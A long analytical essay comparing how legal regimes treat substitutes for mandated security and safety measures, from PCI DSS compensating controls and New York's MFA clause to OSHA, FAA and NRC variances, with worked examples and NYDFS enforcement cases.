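In Britain, the main duties on employers under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* are general, and an Approved Code of Practice can describe how to meet them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, approves these codes after consultation and with a minister's consent, and can revise them or withdraw its approval. Departing from a code is not in itself an offence. But if a prosecutor proves in a criminal trial that a firm departed from a relevant provision, the court must treat the matter covered by that provision as proved against the firm, unless the firm shows that it met the legal requirement in another way.

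Suppose a code calls for a fixed guard on a press, and a factory instead uses a light sensor that stops the press when a hand comes near. The prosecutor only has to prove that the guard was missing. The factory must then convince the court that its sensor satisfied the law. According to HSE's *Proving the offence*, a defendant with such a burden must show that its account is more likely than not to be true, whereas the prosecution normally has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the factory therefore loses. The sensor is in effect a compensating control that a court assesses afterwards.

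The Act gives no matching protection to a firm that followed the code, although HSE advises firms that following a code is enough for the matters it covers. Outside those matters, a firm faces the general duty, which usually requires it to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Here too, the defendant must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A firm may omit a further measure only if the measure's cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. This is stricter than the Sedona Conference's test, under which a firm may omit a control that costs even slightly more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

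European Union product law also uses published standards, but the legal effect comes from following them. When a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body has written at the European Commission's request, its product gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The EU uses this method for products such as toys and machinery, and has extended it to AI. A manufacturer may ignore the standard but must then show by other evidence that its product complies with the law. In both systems, the published route is optional but usually the easiest to defend.

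In the lender's case, a British-style security code might call for MFA and for the repair of serious flaws within 30 days. The prosecutor would prove that the repair was three months late. The lender could avoid conviction by showing that it had protected the server another way, such as by disconnecting it from the internet, but it had done nothing. If the code covered only MFA, the prosecutor would first have to prove that the open flaw exposed customers to a risk. The lender would then have to prove that installing a free fix was not reasonably practicable, and would almost certainly fail. A presumption on the European model would not help the lender either, because it would cover only logins.

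### A list gives a safe harbour

Ohio rewards businesses that maintain recognized cybersecurity programs with a *safe harbour*, a provision that shields a firm from some or all liability if it has taken listed steps. The statute, *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* in the Ohio Revised Code, does not require any business to take the steps. A business that does take them has an affirmative defence, which it must raise and prove, against tort claims that blame a data breach on poor security. The law took effect in November 2018, according to *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis of the statute.

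To qualify, a business must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include those from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the federal security rules for health data. When the publisher revises a framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version. The business may scale its programme to its size, its resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

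Most of the listed frameworks describe how to manage security and leave many of the technical choices open. The payment-card industry's standard is one of the more specific, but Ohio requires a business to combine it with another framework. The safe harbour therefore rewards a well-run programme more than any particular measure. This makes the defence hard to prove. The law firm Vorys' *Client Alert* notes that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A business that relies on the safe harbour to avoid arguing in court about whether its security was reasonable may still have to argue that its programme "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework.

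The lender would probably fail to qualify in Ohio, though its case is stronger there than elsewhere. It must prove that it followed its own programme, and any credible programme would have included repairing known flaws. The lender would argue that the missed repair was one lapse in a programme it otherwise followed. That argument is weak, because the statute allows a programme to match the framework imperfectly but makes no similar allowance for carrying out the programme imperfectly. Losing the defence would not make the lender liable, because the customers would still have to prove negligence. Winning it would protect the lender only from tort claims, not from claims for breach of contract or penalties from regulators.

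Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) write in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* that a safe harbour tends to become a minimum standard, because firms want the protection, and can also become a maximum if they gain nothing by doing more. Large companies may lobby for expensive but not very effective requirements because smaller competitors cannot afford them. Lawmakers can limit these risks by granting a rebuttable presumption instead of full immunity, or by requiring an outside body to certify compliance. However, certification costs money, and Bambauer and Teplinsky acknowledge that there is little good data on which practices make software more secure. Legislatures writing a safe harbour today therefore have to guess which practices to reward.

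### Dempsey's proposal for software makers

In the lender's case, the contract for the flawed software probably disclaimed the manufacturer's responsibility for defects, as software contracts usually do. Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* proposes a way to hold manufacturers liable without requiring perfect software. The scheme has a minimum standard for the product, a safe harbour for manufacturers that followed a good development process, and a flexible test for flaws that neither of these covers.

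According to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Software*, liability would be automatic for software that falls below the minimum. The minimum would specify features that software must or must not have. For example, it would ban default passwords. Dempsey suggests compiling it from official lists of dangerous weaknesses. One such weakness is "path traversal", which lets an outsider fetch files from folders that the program should keep private. If the lender's server had this type of flaw, the customers would have to prove only that the flaw existed and caused their loss.

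If the minimum standard did not cover a flaw, a court would ask whether the product was defective, as it does with cars and lawnmowers. If the flaw was hard to detect, the manufacturer could escape liability by proving it had followed an approved process for writing secure software. Dempsey would count the development process only as a defence, because a company can follow every recommended practice and still sell an insecure product. Dempsey also thinks software users, such as the lender, should be liable for their own failures.

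Jeff Williams, who helped create a well-known list of common software weaknesses, considers the minimum unworkable. Williams argues that every type of vulnerability has some obvious instances and some extremely complex ones, so it would be unfair to blame a developer for all of them. *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) supports the proposal and replies to a broader version of this complaint by pointing out that courts hold restaurants responsible for some cases of food poisoning, even though no restaurant can eliminate every risk of it. This is a good defence of the flexible test, under which a judge can consider how hard a flaw was to find. But it does not really answer Williams, who objects to the part of the scheme where liability is automatic. The minimum would be easier to defend if it contained only features that anyone can check, such as the absence of a default password, and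 left types of flaw to the flexible test.

### Which arrangement gives the mandate most force

The lender would probably lose under all four arrangements, because each mandate or list that protected it covered logins, and the intruder did not log in. The opposite case, in which the lender repairs every flaw promptly but has no MFA and a thief gets in with a stolen password, shows the differences between the arrangements more clearly.

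| Arrangement | MFA in place, known flaw ignored | Flaws fixed, MFA missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules apply | Regulator proves the repair was late; lender loses | Regulator proves MFA was missing; lender loses unless it had an approved substitute |
| Specific rule replaces part of the duty | Regulator proves a recognised hazard outside the MFA rule; lender loses | Regulator proves MFA was missing; lender loses |
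| Code shifts the burden of proof | Prosecutor proves the lender departed from the code; lender has no alternative to show and loses | Prosecutor proves the lender departed from the code; lender wins if it shows it met the duty another way |
| List gives a safe harbour | Lender must prove it followed its programme; it probably loses the defence, but customers must still prove negligence | Lender keeps the defence if its framework and programme did not call for MFA; otherwise customers must prove negligence |

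A mandate has little force of its own in Ohio, where a business without MFA loses at most a legal defence. A British-style code puts more pressure on the firm but lets it use another method if it can prove that the method met the duty. In New York and under the workplace-safety rule, the measure is compulsory, and the regulator does not have to show that omitting it was unreasonable.

The workplace-safety rule gives the mandate the most force, because it also settles what the general duty requires for the hazard in question. An employer that breaks the standard is in violation, and one that meets it has usually done enough. This works well for a saw guard, because the hazard does not change in response to the guard, but badly for security, because intruders adapt. A firm with an outdated form of MFA could rely on the mandate until somebody proved that the firm knew the MFA was inadequate.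 New York's arrangement therefore suits security better, although a company there cannot tell from the list of controls alone whether it has done enough.

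## How a compensating-control clause works

A New York lender without multi-factor authentication on one of its systems still complies with the mandate if its security chief has approved a substitute. The strength of a mandate therefore depends partly on the clause that allows substitutes. These clauses vary widely, but their drafters all face the same six choices: what triggers the option, what the substitute must equal, who approves it, what the firm must document, how long the approval lasts and who must be told.

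### Six settings

A compensating-control clause can require that a firm be unable to meet the original requirement, or it can let the firm choose a substitute. New York uses both approaches in a single regulation. A company may replace encryption of stored data only if it finds encryption infeasible, but its security chief can approve a substitute for MFA even on a system where MFA would work. Requiring inability excludes firms that merely want to save money, but it also excludes firms that could comply and have found something better.

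A compensating-control clause may require the substitute to equal the mandated measure or to achieve that measure's purpose. Suppose a regulator requires a fence that delays intruders for one minute so that guards have time to arrive, but the guards at one site need three minutes. A ditch that delays intruders for one minute would equal the fence but still leave the site unprotected. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the substitute to meet both tests, as American nuclear rules do.

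The timing of approval affects who has to provide the evidence. If a regulator must approve a substitute in advance, the firm needs good evidence to get approval. If an inspector first sees the substitute two years later, the inspector needs good evidence to overturn an arrangement that has caused no visible trouble. A written analysis lets a second person find mistakes, whereas a signature proves only that somebody approved the substitute.

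An approval can run until a fixed date or continue indefinitely with periodic reviews. If nobody acts, a substitute with an expiry date lapses, while one with a yearly review usually continues. The clause can also require the firm to tell its regulator, customers or workers about the substitute, so that someone who had no part in approving it can object.

These settings affect one another. Letting firms choose freely is fairly safe when a regulator must agree first, and much less safe when the firm approves its own choice.

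### The payment card criteria

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, contains one of the most detailed compensating-control clauses. It is a private standard for businesses that store, process or transmit payment card data. Card brands and merchants' banks decide who must prove compliance. The current version, 4.0.1, gives a firm two ways to depart from a requirement. If the firm cannot meet the requirement as written, it may use a compensating control. If it prefers another method, it may use the "customized approach".

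To use a compensating control, a firm needs a "legitimate and documented" technical or business constraint. In a presentation, O'Connor and Bloomfield, two managers at the Council, reject poor planning and convenience in pleasing customers as reasons. An assessor must still decide whether other constraints, such as a high price, are legitimate. The two managers illustrate compensating controls with an invented rule that staff must cycle to work to limit air pollution. A company that runs a shuttle bus in bad weather has a compensating control, but an employee who comes by quad bike has broken the rule.

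Appendix B of the standard then sets the equivalence test. A compensating control must:

- meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement;
- provide a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk that the requirement addresses;
- go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements;
- address any additional risk that comes from not meeting the requirement;
- address the requirement now and in the future, since a firm cannot use a compensating control to excuse a task it missed in the past.

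The "above and beyond" criterion stops firms from counting the same measure twice. The standard gives the example of administrators' passwords that travel across a network unencrypted. A firm cannot compensate by making the passwords complex and locking accounts after repeated wrong guesses, because it already has to do both and neither would stop an eavesdropper from reading the password. A firm may count a measure that the standard requires only in some other area, and it may combine existing measures with new ones. For example, if a software maker has not yet released a security fix, the firm could isolate the affected part of its network, admit only the devices that need to connect, and monitor all traffic that reaches the flaw.

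The firm records its case on a worksheet with six entries: the constraint, the substitute, the objective, any added risk, how the firm tested the substitute, and how it will maintain it. According to *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI*, a post by the assessment company SecureTrust, each requirement needs its own worksheet even if one substitute covers several. An assessor must re-evaluate every compensating control at each annual assessment, and the results go into the report that the firm sends to its bank or card brand. Some firms complete a self-assessment questionnaire instead, which makes the process much less independent.

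### An old server without MFA

Suppose a retailer settles card payments on an old server that accepts only a username and password, and the company that wrote its software has closed. Six clerks log in over the office network. Since the end of March 2025, PCI DSS has required MFA for nearly all network access to the cardholder data environment, the systems that handle card data.

The retailer may not need a compensating control. The standard accepts MFA at the entrance to the card network in place of MFA on each system inside it. A gateway that checks a hardware key and a password before connecting a clerk to the server would meet the requirement as written, and a competent assessor would ask about this first. Assume that the retailer has tested such gateways and documented a technical constraint, which is that the old software loses payments when its traffic passes through one.

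The retailer first proposes stricter password rules: 16 characters, a lockout after five wrong guesses and a change every 90 days. This proposal fails. The standard already requires lockouts and complex passwords, and where a password is the only proof of identity, it also requires either a change every 90 days or continuous automated checks on the account. The extra characters go slightly beyond the standard, but they don't protect against a thief who tricks a clerk into typing the password on a fake login page, which is the kind of attack MFA is meant to stop.

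The retailer instead sets up a firewall so that the server accepts logins from only two workstations, which have their own cabling and no access to email or the web. The workstations are in a locked room that opens only with a clerk's personal badge. An alarm sounds if anyone uses the account of a clerk who has not badged in that day, and the retailer monitors all traffic to the server.

This package should pass. As with MFA, a thief with a stolen password would also need something else, here a badge or a way to break into the room. Against a thief in another country, the locked room may well be stronger than a code sent by text message, because the clerk has no code to give away. PCI DSS requires firms to restrict physical access to card data. Assuming that this rule does not already oblige the retailer to lock the clerks' workstations away, the retailer can count the locked room as a measure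 from another area. The firewall rules and the badge alarm are new.

The package adds one risk. A clerk in the room could log in with a colleague's password, which a personal hardware key would have prevented. The alarm detects this only when the colleague is absent, so the retailer also points a camera at the workstations. The retailer must then keep testing the door, the firewall and the alarm. These controls do not excuse any period after March 2025 when the clerks logged in with passwords alone.

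The assessor has to reach this verdict by reasoning about how a thief might get in. Researchers have measured how often MFA stops someone with a stolen password, but the retailer has no such figure for its locked room. Another assessor might reasonably worry more about dishonest clerks and reject the package.

### Meeting the objective another way

A firm can use the customized approach, which the PCI Security Standards Council added in 2022, even if it is able to meet the original requirement. *PCI DSS v4.0*, an article by the Council introducing the standard, says that stakeholders wanted more flexibility to innovate. Most requirements in the standard now come with a stated objective, and a firm may design its own control to achieve it. The control should "meet or exceed" the security of the original requirement, which sounds a little stricter than the "similar" defence expected of a compensating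 control.

A customized control also takes more work. The firm must analyse the risk for each one, test and monitor the control, and keep evidence that it is effective. The assessor has to devise new test procedures, whereas the ordinary route has them printed beside each requirement. The Council intends this option for organisations with strong risk management, such as those with a dedicated risk department. A firm that assesses itself must bring in a qualified assessor to use it. Some requirements have no stated objective, so they cannot be met with a customized control.

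The more broadly the Council worded the objective, the more freedom a firm gains. The objective behind the 90-day rule is that nobody can use an undetected stolen password indefinitely. A firm could achieve that in several ways, such as issuing a new password for every shift. The objective behind the MFA requirement is that nobody can enter the card environment with a single authentication factor. This nearly restates the mandate, so the firm has little choice except another form of MFA.

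The retailer's locked room might therefore fail under the customized approach, because the server itself still checks only a password. It has a better chance as a compensating control, because the firm can name a different objective from the official one on the worksheet, provided that the control meets the Appendix B criteria. The firm has to pick one route for each system, since the standard does not allow a compensating control to make up for a customized control that falls short. It can use different routes for different systems under the same requirement.

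### Who may judge the substitute

Outside assessors do much to make the payment card criteria effective, but an assessor who helps a client design a substitute will find it hard to fail that substitute later. The standard already barred assessors from testing customized controls they had helped to design or implement. In June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council issued further guidance, summarised in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, confirming that this bar applies equally to compensating controls. The firm is responsible for developing, implementing and maintaining the substitute.

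Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS*, a commentary by an accounting firm that performs these assessments, says that the guidance clarifies existing rules without adding new ones, but the guidance still seems to affect an established practice. SecureTrust's author reports that some assessors write the compensating-control worksheet themselves, and describes working on it jointly with the client. Even when the client designed the substitute, the worksheet has to explain how it achieves the objective and deals with the added risk, and an assessor who has written that explanation is badly placed to find its weak points.

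The Council also warns that an assessor may be unable to validate a control if the firm's documents are incomplete, even if the control works well. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the firm, because the firm knows its own systems and is asking for the exception.

### Four clauses in public law

New York's clause for multi-factor authentication (MFA), in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, is only two sentences long. It requires the security chief's written approval and yearly review, but no constraint, analysis or test, and it does not specify what the security chief should compare.

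Under US workplace law, the regulator decides whether an employer may depart from a safety standard. Section 6(d) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act allows an employer to apply to OSHA for a permanent variance. An employer that could comply with the standard may still apply, but it must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that its workers will be as safe as they would be under the standard. The employer must notify the workers, who can take part in a hearing. OSHA's order sets the conditions that the employer must maintain. After six months, the employer, the workers or OSHA can seek to change or revoke the order.

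The Act has a separate provision for an employer that cannot meet a new standard in time because it lacks the necessary specialists or equipment. The employer can apply for a temporary variance without proving equal safety, but it must take all available steps to protect its workers and have a programme for complying as soon as possible. The variance lasts for a year at most, and OSHA can renew it only twice. The Act therefore requires equal protection only for lasting exceptions, which seems sensible.

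Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that the design meets the applicable airworthiness rules. Under section 21.21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA may also accept a design that departs from a rule if other factors compensate and provide an "equivalent level of safety". Suppose a rule requires a separate warning light for each door, and a manufacturer wants to show all the doors on one screen. The manufacturer would have to convince the FAA that pilots will notice an open door at least as reliably. The same section requires the FAA to find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so a manufacturer cannot rely on individually acceptable substitutes if together they make the aircraft unsafe.

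Nuclear plants must protect their reactors against sabotage, under rules that combine broad objectives with specific measures. According to the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may authorise an alternative to a specific measure if the alternative meets the broad objectives and gives equivalent protection. The operator must submit an analysis showing that the protection is at least equal, and must get approval before making the change. For vehicle barriers, the operator must also show that the alternative protects against attackers arriving by vehicle and against vehicle bombs, and that the extra protection from full compliance would not justify its cost.

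A separate provision covers broken equipment. If an alarm fails, the operator must provide equivalent protection, perhaps by posting a guard, within a time set in its security plan. The operator doesn't have to apply to the NRC first, because the protection can't wait for an application.

| | PCI DSS compensating control | New York MFA | Workplace variance (permanent) | Aircraft design | Nuclear plant security |
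|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Inability | Choice | Choice | Choice | Choice |
| **Must equal** | Intent and rigour, with similar defence | "Reasonably equivalent or more secure" | Safety under the standard | Level of safety under the rule | Broad objectives and the measure replaced |
| **Who approves** | Assessor | Firm's security chief | OSHA | FAA, before certification | NRC, before the change |
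| **Documents** | Six-part worksheet | Written approval | Application and evidence | Evidence for the FAA's finding | Technical analysis |
| **Duration** | Assessed yearly | Reviewed yearly | Until changed or revoked | Normally the life of the design | Until the licence changes |
| **Who is told** | Bank or card brand | Nobody, unless the regulator asks | OSHA, workers and the public | FAA | NRC |

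None of the four public clauses requires that a firm be unable to meet the original requirement. OSHA, the FAA and the NRC can do without that condition because each examines the substitute and can refuse it. The Council does not examine substitutes, but it limits them to firms with a real constraint and requires a detailed worksheet. New York has neither safeguard for MFA, so the result depends almost entirely on one employee's judgement and on what the regulator does afterwards.

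### The nuclear rules under revision

In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to remove many of the specific measures from the nuclear security rules, including a minimum of ten armed responders, a fixed level of outdoor lighting, and strips of ground beside barriers kept clear so that intruders are easier to see. Each operator would choose its own way to detect, assess, intercept and stop attackers. The NRC would judge a new plant's choices when it reviewed the security plan, and would check changes at existing plants through inspections. The rule was still a proposal in early September, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* urged the NRC to consider the public comments on all its proposals together.

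The clause on alternative measures would remain, and the NRC would add ready-made alternatives in areas such as physical barriers and armed response. An operator would have to analyse its site before using one. A plant that wanted to rely entirely on the police or other off-site responders would also need the NRC's approval in advance.

The old clause would be needed less often. Under the current rule, an operator that wants eight armed responders has to show that its plan protects the reactor as well as a force of ten would. Without that number, it would instead have to show that eight people can protect the reactor against the attack it is required to prepare for. This test is more direct but harder for an inspector, who can currently begin by counting responders. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save between $561 million and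 $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for industry. The estimate does not measure whether the plants would be as well protected.

### Why regulators accept substitutes

Firms most commonly argue for a compensating control on the grounds that their equipment is old. Lauren Holloway, who directs data security standards at the PCI Security Standards Council, says that firms often use these controls for an old system or process that they cannot update. Without one, the retailer in the example would have to replace its server at once, stop taking cards or break the rule, and would probably be most tempted to break the rule. O'Connor and Bloomfield report a questionnaire for assessment companies in which requirements on identifying and authenticating users produced 123 examples of compensating controls, compared with 68 for protecting stored data and 45 for developing secure systems. Logins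 are evidently a frequent problem, though the figures do not show what share of firms use compensating controls.

A compensating-control clause can also allow a site to use better technology than the rule specifies. The nuclear lighting rule requires 0.2 foot-candles, a dim light that lets a guard see an intruder. The NRC now says that modern detection systems have better range and accuracy than a person watching under that light. A plant with good thermal cameras gains little from the lamps, but it would have to keep them on if the rule allowed no alternative. A clause that applied only when a plant was unable to comply would not help, because any plant can install lamps.

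Sometimes the mandated measure is itself dangerous. OSHA's rules for tunnel workers who breathe compressed air include timetables from the early 1970s for bringing them back to normal pressure. Contractors have obtained variances to use newer timetables, in which the workers breathe oxygen, after arguing that the old ones cause more decompression sickness. At nuclear plants, keeping guards at exposed posts during severe weather could kill them. The operator may then suspend the affected measures if no adequate or equivalent alternative is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the suspension, and the plant must report it and restore the measures as soon as conditions permit.

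These arguments support different kinds of clause. The retailer needs an exception until it can replace its server, while the plant with thermal cameras needs a permanent one. If firms keep asking for the same permanent substitute, writing it into the rule is less work for the regulator than judging it again for every applicant. The Council has done this in one of its MFA requirements, which exempts accounts that use only phishing-resistant login methods. A firm with such logins no longer has to argue that they are as good as MFA, and its assessor can go back to checking that they are in place.

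## When the firm judges its own substitute

A New York company can rely on a substitute for multi-factor authentication (MFA) as soon as its security chief approves it in writing. The regulator may not see the substitute until an examination years later or a security breach. Until then, the only person who has compared it with MFA works for the company that wanted to use it.

A firm that judges its own substitute often gains by approving it. Suppose MFA on an awkward old system would cost a lender $400,000 a year and a substitute would cost $100,000. The substitute adds a 2 percent chance each year of a break-in that does $20 million of damage, $5 million to the lender and $15 million to its customers. The extra expected harm is $400,000 a year, more than the $300,000 saved, so the substitute is worse overall. But the lender bears only $100,000 of that yearly harm, so it comes out $200,000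 a year ahead.

Even an honest security chief can approve a poor substitute. The substitute saves money this year, and the colleagues who run the old system will ask for it in person, while a break-in may never happen. But a security chief who approves a poor substitute may lose the job after a break-in, and has to co-sign the company's yearly compliance filing. Many security chiefs would probably prefer MFA anyway, and a mandate gives them an argument to use with whoever controls the budget. The substitution clause weakens that argument, because colleagues can reply that the security chief could sign off on a substitute instead.

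Even an impartial security chief would struggle to make the comparison. Microsoft's estimate of what MFA achieves came from well over a billion accounts, and no company has anything like that much data on its own substitute. It could hire testers to attack the substitute, but a small number of tests proves little. To be 95 percent confident that a control lets through no more than 1 percent of attacks, a company needs 299 attempts with no successes, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Twenty failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 14 percent at the same confidence level. The attempts must also resemble the attacks the company will face, which nobody knows in advance.

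The clause also makes violations harder to prove. If a system lacks MFA but the company can produce a signed approval, the inspector must show that the substitute is not "reasonably equivalent". The inspector has no better data than the company, and the word "reasonably" allows some shortfall, so a doubtful case will tend to be decided in the company's favor. By contrast, a doubtful case is decided against an employer applying for a permanent variance from a US workplace safety standard.

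### Two weak controls counted as one strong one

An easy mistake in comparing controls is to multiply their failure rates. Suppose a lender's MFA would let through 1 percent of the attacks on its accounts, and the lender proposes two other controls instead. Its server will accept logins only from laptops it recognises, and it will also check for a certificate, a small file the lender installs on each laptop to identify it. Hired testers try to log in from outside with stolen passwords, and each control on its own lets through 10 percent of their attempts. The security chief reasons that an intruder must get past both, multiplies 0.1 by 0.1, gets 1 percent and approves the substitution.

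The multiplication is correct only if getting past one control makes it no easier to get past the other. Suppose that 20 percent of real attacks come from a staff laptop that an intruder has already taken over, perhaps because an employee opened an infected attachment. The server recognises the laptop and finds the certificate on it, so all of these attacks succeed. The other 80 percent succeed 1 percent of the time, as the security chief calculated. The share of all attacks that get through is

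0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208,

or 20.8 percent, about 21 times the figure in the approval.

More generally, let *a* and *b* be the shares of ordinary attacks that each control lets through, and let *c* be the share of attacks that defeat both controls at once. The share of all attacks that gets past both controls is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 10 percent, raising *c* from zero to 1 percent roughly doubles that share, from 1 percent to 2 percent.

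| Attacks that defeat both controls | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 20.8% |

Strengthening the two controls hardly helps. If each let through only 1 percent of the testers' attempts, the total would still be slightly above 20 percent. Replacing the certificate with a check that does not depend on the laptop, such as a phone call to the employee before the server opens the account, helps much more. If that call stopped 90 percent of each kind of attack, including those from captured laptops, the total would be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 2.8 percent.

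The comparison is fair only if MFA faces the same attacks. The 1 percent in this example is a share of all attacks, which assumes a form of MFA that usually works even when the intruder controls the laptop. Some forms do not, because the intruder can wait for the employee to log in and then take over the session. If MFA failed against every captured laptop and stopped 99 percent of the other attacks, it would also let through 20.8 percent, exactly as many as the lender's substitute. The security chief is therefore either badly wrong or right by accident, depending on the form of MFA. The test results would be the same either way, because the testers never started from a captured laptop.

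### Which weaker methods New York accepts

Many offices already use recognised laptops and certificates, and New York's Department of Financial Services has changed its position on them more than once. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the department's comments on the 2023 amendment suggested that an office workstation, laptop or phone could sometimes serve as one of the two types of proof that MFA needs. In December 2025 the department published FAQs that largely ruled this out. According to Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs* (2026), a device now counts as "something you have" only if it gives cryptographic proof of possession, which roughly means that it must hold a secret key and prove this mathematically at each login. Device recognition and certificates stored in software are not enough, because an intruder can copy or bypass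 them.

The department revised two of the answers early in 2026. One revision named three methods that fall short of MFA but that a company may combine with other security controls to form a compensating control:

- device identifiers without cryptographic proof of possession;
- software certificates that are not cryptographically bound, so that an intruder may be able to copy them;
- device or credential checks that rely on conditional trust stored in software.

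This concession is reasonable in itself, because a recognised laptop keeps out a thief who has only a password, and companies had built systems around the department's earlier comments. But the invented lender's two controls are both on the list, and all three methods can depend on the same laptop. A company that combines these methods only with each other may have the 20.8 percent problem, while adding a locked room to one of them would protect against a different kind of attack. The security chief decides whether the combination is strong enough.

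The other revision concerned public websites. According to Alston & Bird, the December version required a company that left MFA off a website to have its security chief document that the site held no private information, opened no unprotected route to other systems and posed no material risk. The revised answer instead lists the circumstances in which a public website might need MFA. Mayer Brown note that the department still recommends documenting the decision. The change spares companies paperwork for marketing pages, but an inspector who thinks a site needs MFA must now start by explaining why.

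It is also unclear which form of MFA a substitute has to equal. The department still allows push prompts, where an employee taps "approve" on a phone, although it warns that people may approve an intruder's request by accident or to stop the notifications. It advises companies to limit repeated requests, show employees where each request came from, and make them type in a number from the login screen. A substitute that is only as good as a push prompt without these safeguards might satisfy the clause and still be much worse than a hardware key.

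In a February 2026 webinar on the rules, three department officials stressed that the security chief must document the finding of equivalence, according to the legal blog InsureReinsure (2026). Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's new MFA guidance* (2026) adds that examiners often concentrate on whether the decision was reasonable and the documents support it. That is sensible where nobody can measure equivalence directly, and it catches thoughtless approvals. But examiners who mainly judge the reasoning could approve a weak control because the memo defending it is persuasive.

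The lender's calculation overlooks that the laptop is a single point of failure, and the department seems aware of this kind of error. In September 2026 it issued guidance on the risk assessments behind companies' security programmes. Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* reports that companies must be able to show how the assessment shaped their compensating controls. Examiners and investigators kept finding weaknesses, including a failure to account for interconnected risks and single points of failure.

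### What New York has penalised

The best-documented case on the substitution clause is that of National Securities, a brokerage and insurance firm that agreed to pay $3 million in April 2021. Intruders got into its systems or its affiliate's four times between 2018 and 2020, probably by phishing in each case. In September 2019 an intruder used an employee's email account to ask human resources to redirect the employee's salary. In April 2020 an intruder who had entered a broker's email account moved money out of a client's account. The affiliate that the broker worked with refunded its customers and lost $400,000. It had turned on MFA for its employees but not yet for independent contractors such as the broker.

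The firm did not have MFA or an equivalent in place for all its email users until 14 August 2020, according to Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* (2021). It also used more than 60 outside applications that held personal information, and some still lacked MFA when it settled. Yet in January 2019 it had certified that it complied with the regulation throughout 2018. According to Data Protection Report, the firm's security chief had approved no alternative controls in writing.

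The missing approval made the regulator's case much simpler. Debevoise's *Effective Access Controls, Timely Breach Notification and Other Takeaways* (2021) notes that National Securities appears to have had some controls meant to reduce the risk from its gaps in MFA. If the regulation had accepted any equivalent measure, the department would have had to argue about how well those controls worked. Instead, it could point out that no one had approved them. The department also charged the firm with false certification, which needed no technical argument because the firm had declared full compliance while its email lacked both MFA and an approved substitute. According to Alston & Bird, this was the first announced order to fault a company for a false annual certification.

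Written approval does some good even when the approver is not independent, because it identifies a responsible person, fixes a date and stops a company from inventing a substitute after a break-in. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *NYDFS Imposes Heavy Fine and Adopts Expansive View of Multi-Factor Authentication Requirements* (2021) describes the department's reading of the mandate as expansive. But the mandate's scope was a separate question from whether National Securities had a valid substitute, and the firm had no document showing that it did.

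The later cases also mostly involve missing measures. Healthplex, an insurance agent and adjuster, paid $2 million in August 2025 after a phishing attack on an employee's email account. Steptoe's *Three key takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex settlement* attributes the lack of MFA on web access to the company's move to a new email system in 2021. The mailbox held more than 100,000 emails, and the intrusion exposed health and other personal data on tens of thousands of people.

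In October 2025 eight car insurers agreed to pay more than $19 million to the department and the state's attorney general over the theft of driver's licence numbers and other data through online quotation tools and agents' portals. Mondaq's *Cyber enforcement hits hard* lists improper annual certifications among the violations, so false certification was still a useful charge four years after National Securities.

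In November 2026 the department fined Rocket Mortgage $2 million and Mr. Cooper, a rival that Rocket had bought, $4.75 million. *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026) describes six intrusions into Rocket employees' email between December 2019 and August 2021. In three of them, a software migration had let the intruder in without MFA. In the other three, MFA was working, but employees approved the intruder's request. An employee at Residential Mortgage Services, which paid $1.5 million in March 2021, had also approved false requests. The employee approved four in one day and reported the fifth the next morning or later that day, after the intruder had been in the account.

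At Mr. Cooper, intruders phoned the help desk, pretended to be employees and obtained temporary passwords. The breach exposed data on 14.7 million current and former customers. Any comparison between MFA and a substitute would need to include this kind of attack, because intruders can get past either one if the help desk gives them new credentials.

As the law firms and reporters describe them, none of these settlements was based on a signed substitute that the department judged too weak. They show that the department will act when a company has neither MFA nor a signature, but not how good the signed substitutes are or how often the department would win an argument about one. A poor substitute is also hard to discover until it fails. The department learned of Rocket's six unreported incidents only from an on-site examination in October 2021, five years before the fine. A bad approval that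 has not yet led to a break-in leaves even less evidence for an examiner to find.

The yearly certification is a weaker check on signed substitutes than it was on National Securities. Companies now certify "material compliance", which InsureReinsure describes as a judgement the company makes in light of its risk assessment. A security chief who has approved a substitute in good faith will naturally judge that the company complied, so signing the certification adds little to having signed the substitute.

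### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks provide better evidence of how accurate self-assessment is, because researchers can compare a bank's predictions with whether its borrowers default. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The amount required depends on each loan's risk weight. The regulator sets the weights under the standard method, while under the model-based method a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and a formula turns that estimate into a weight.

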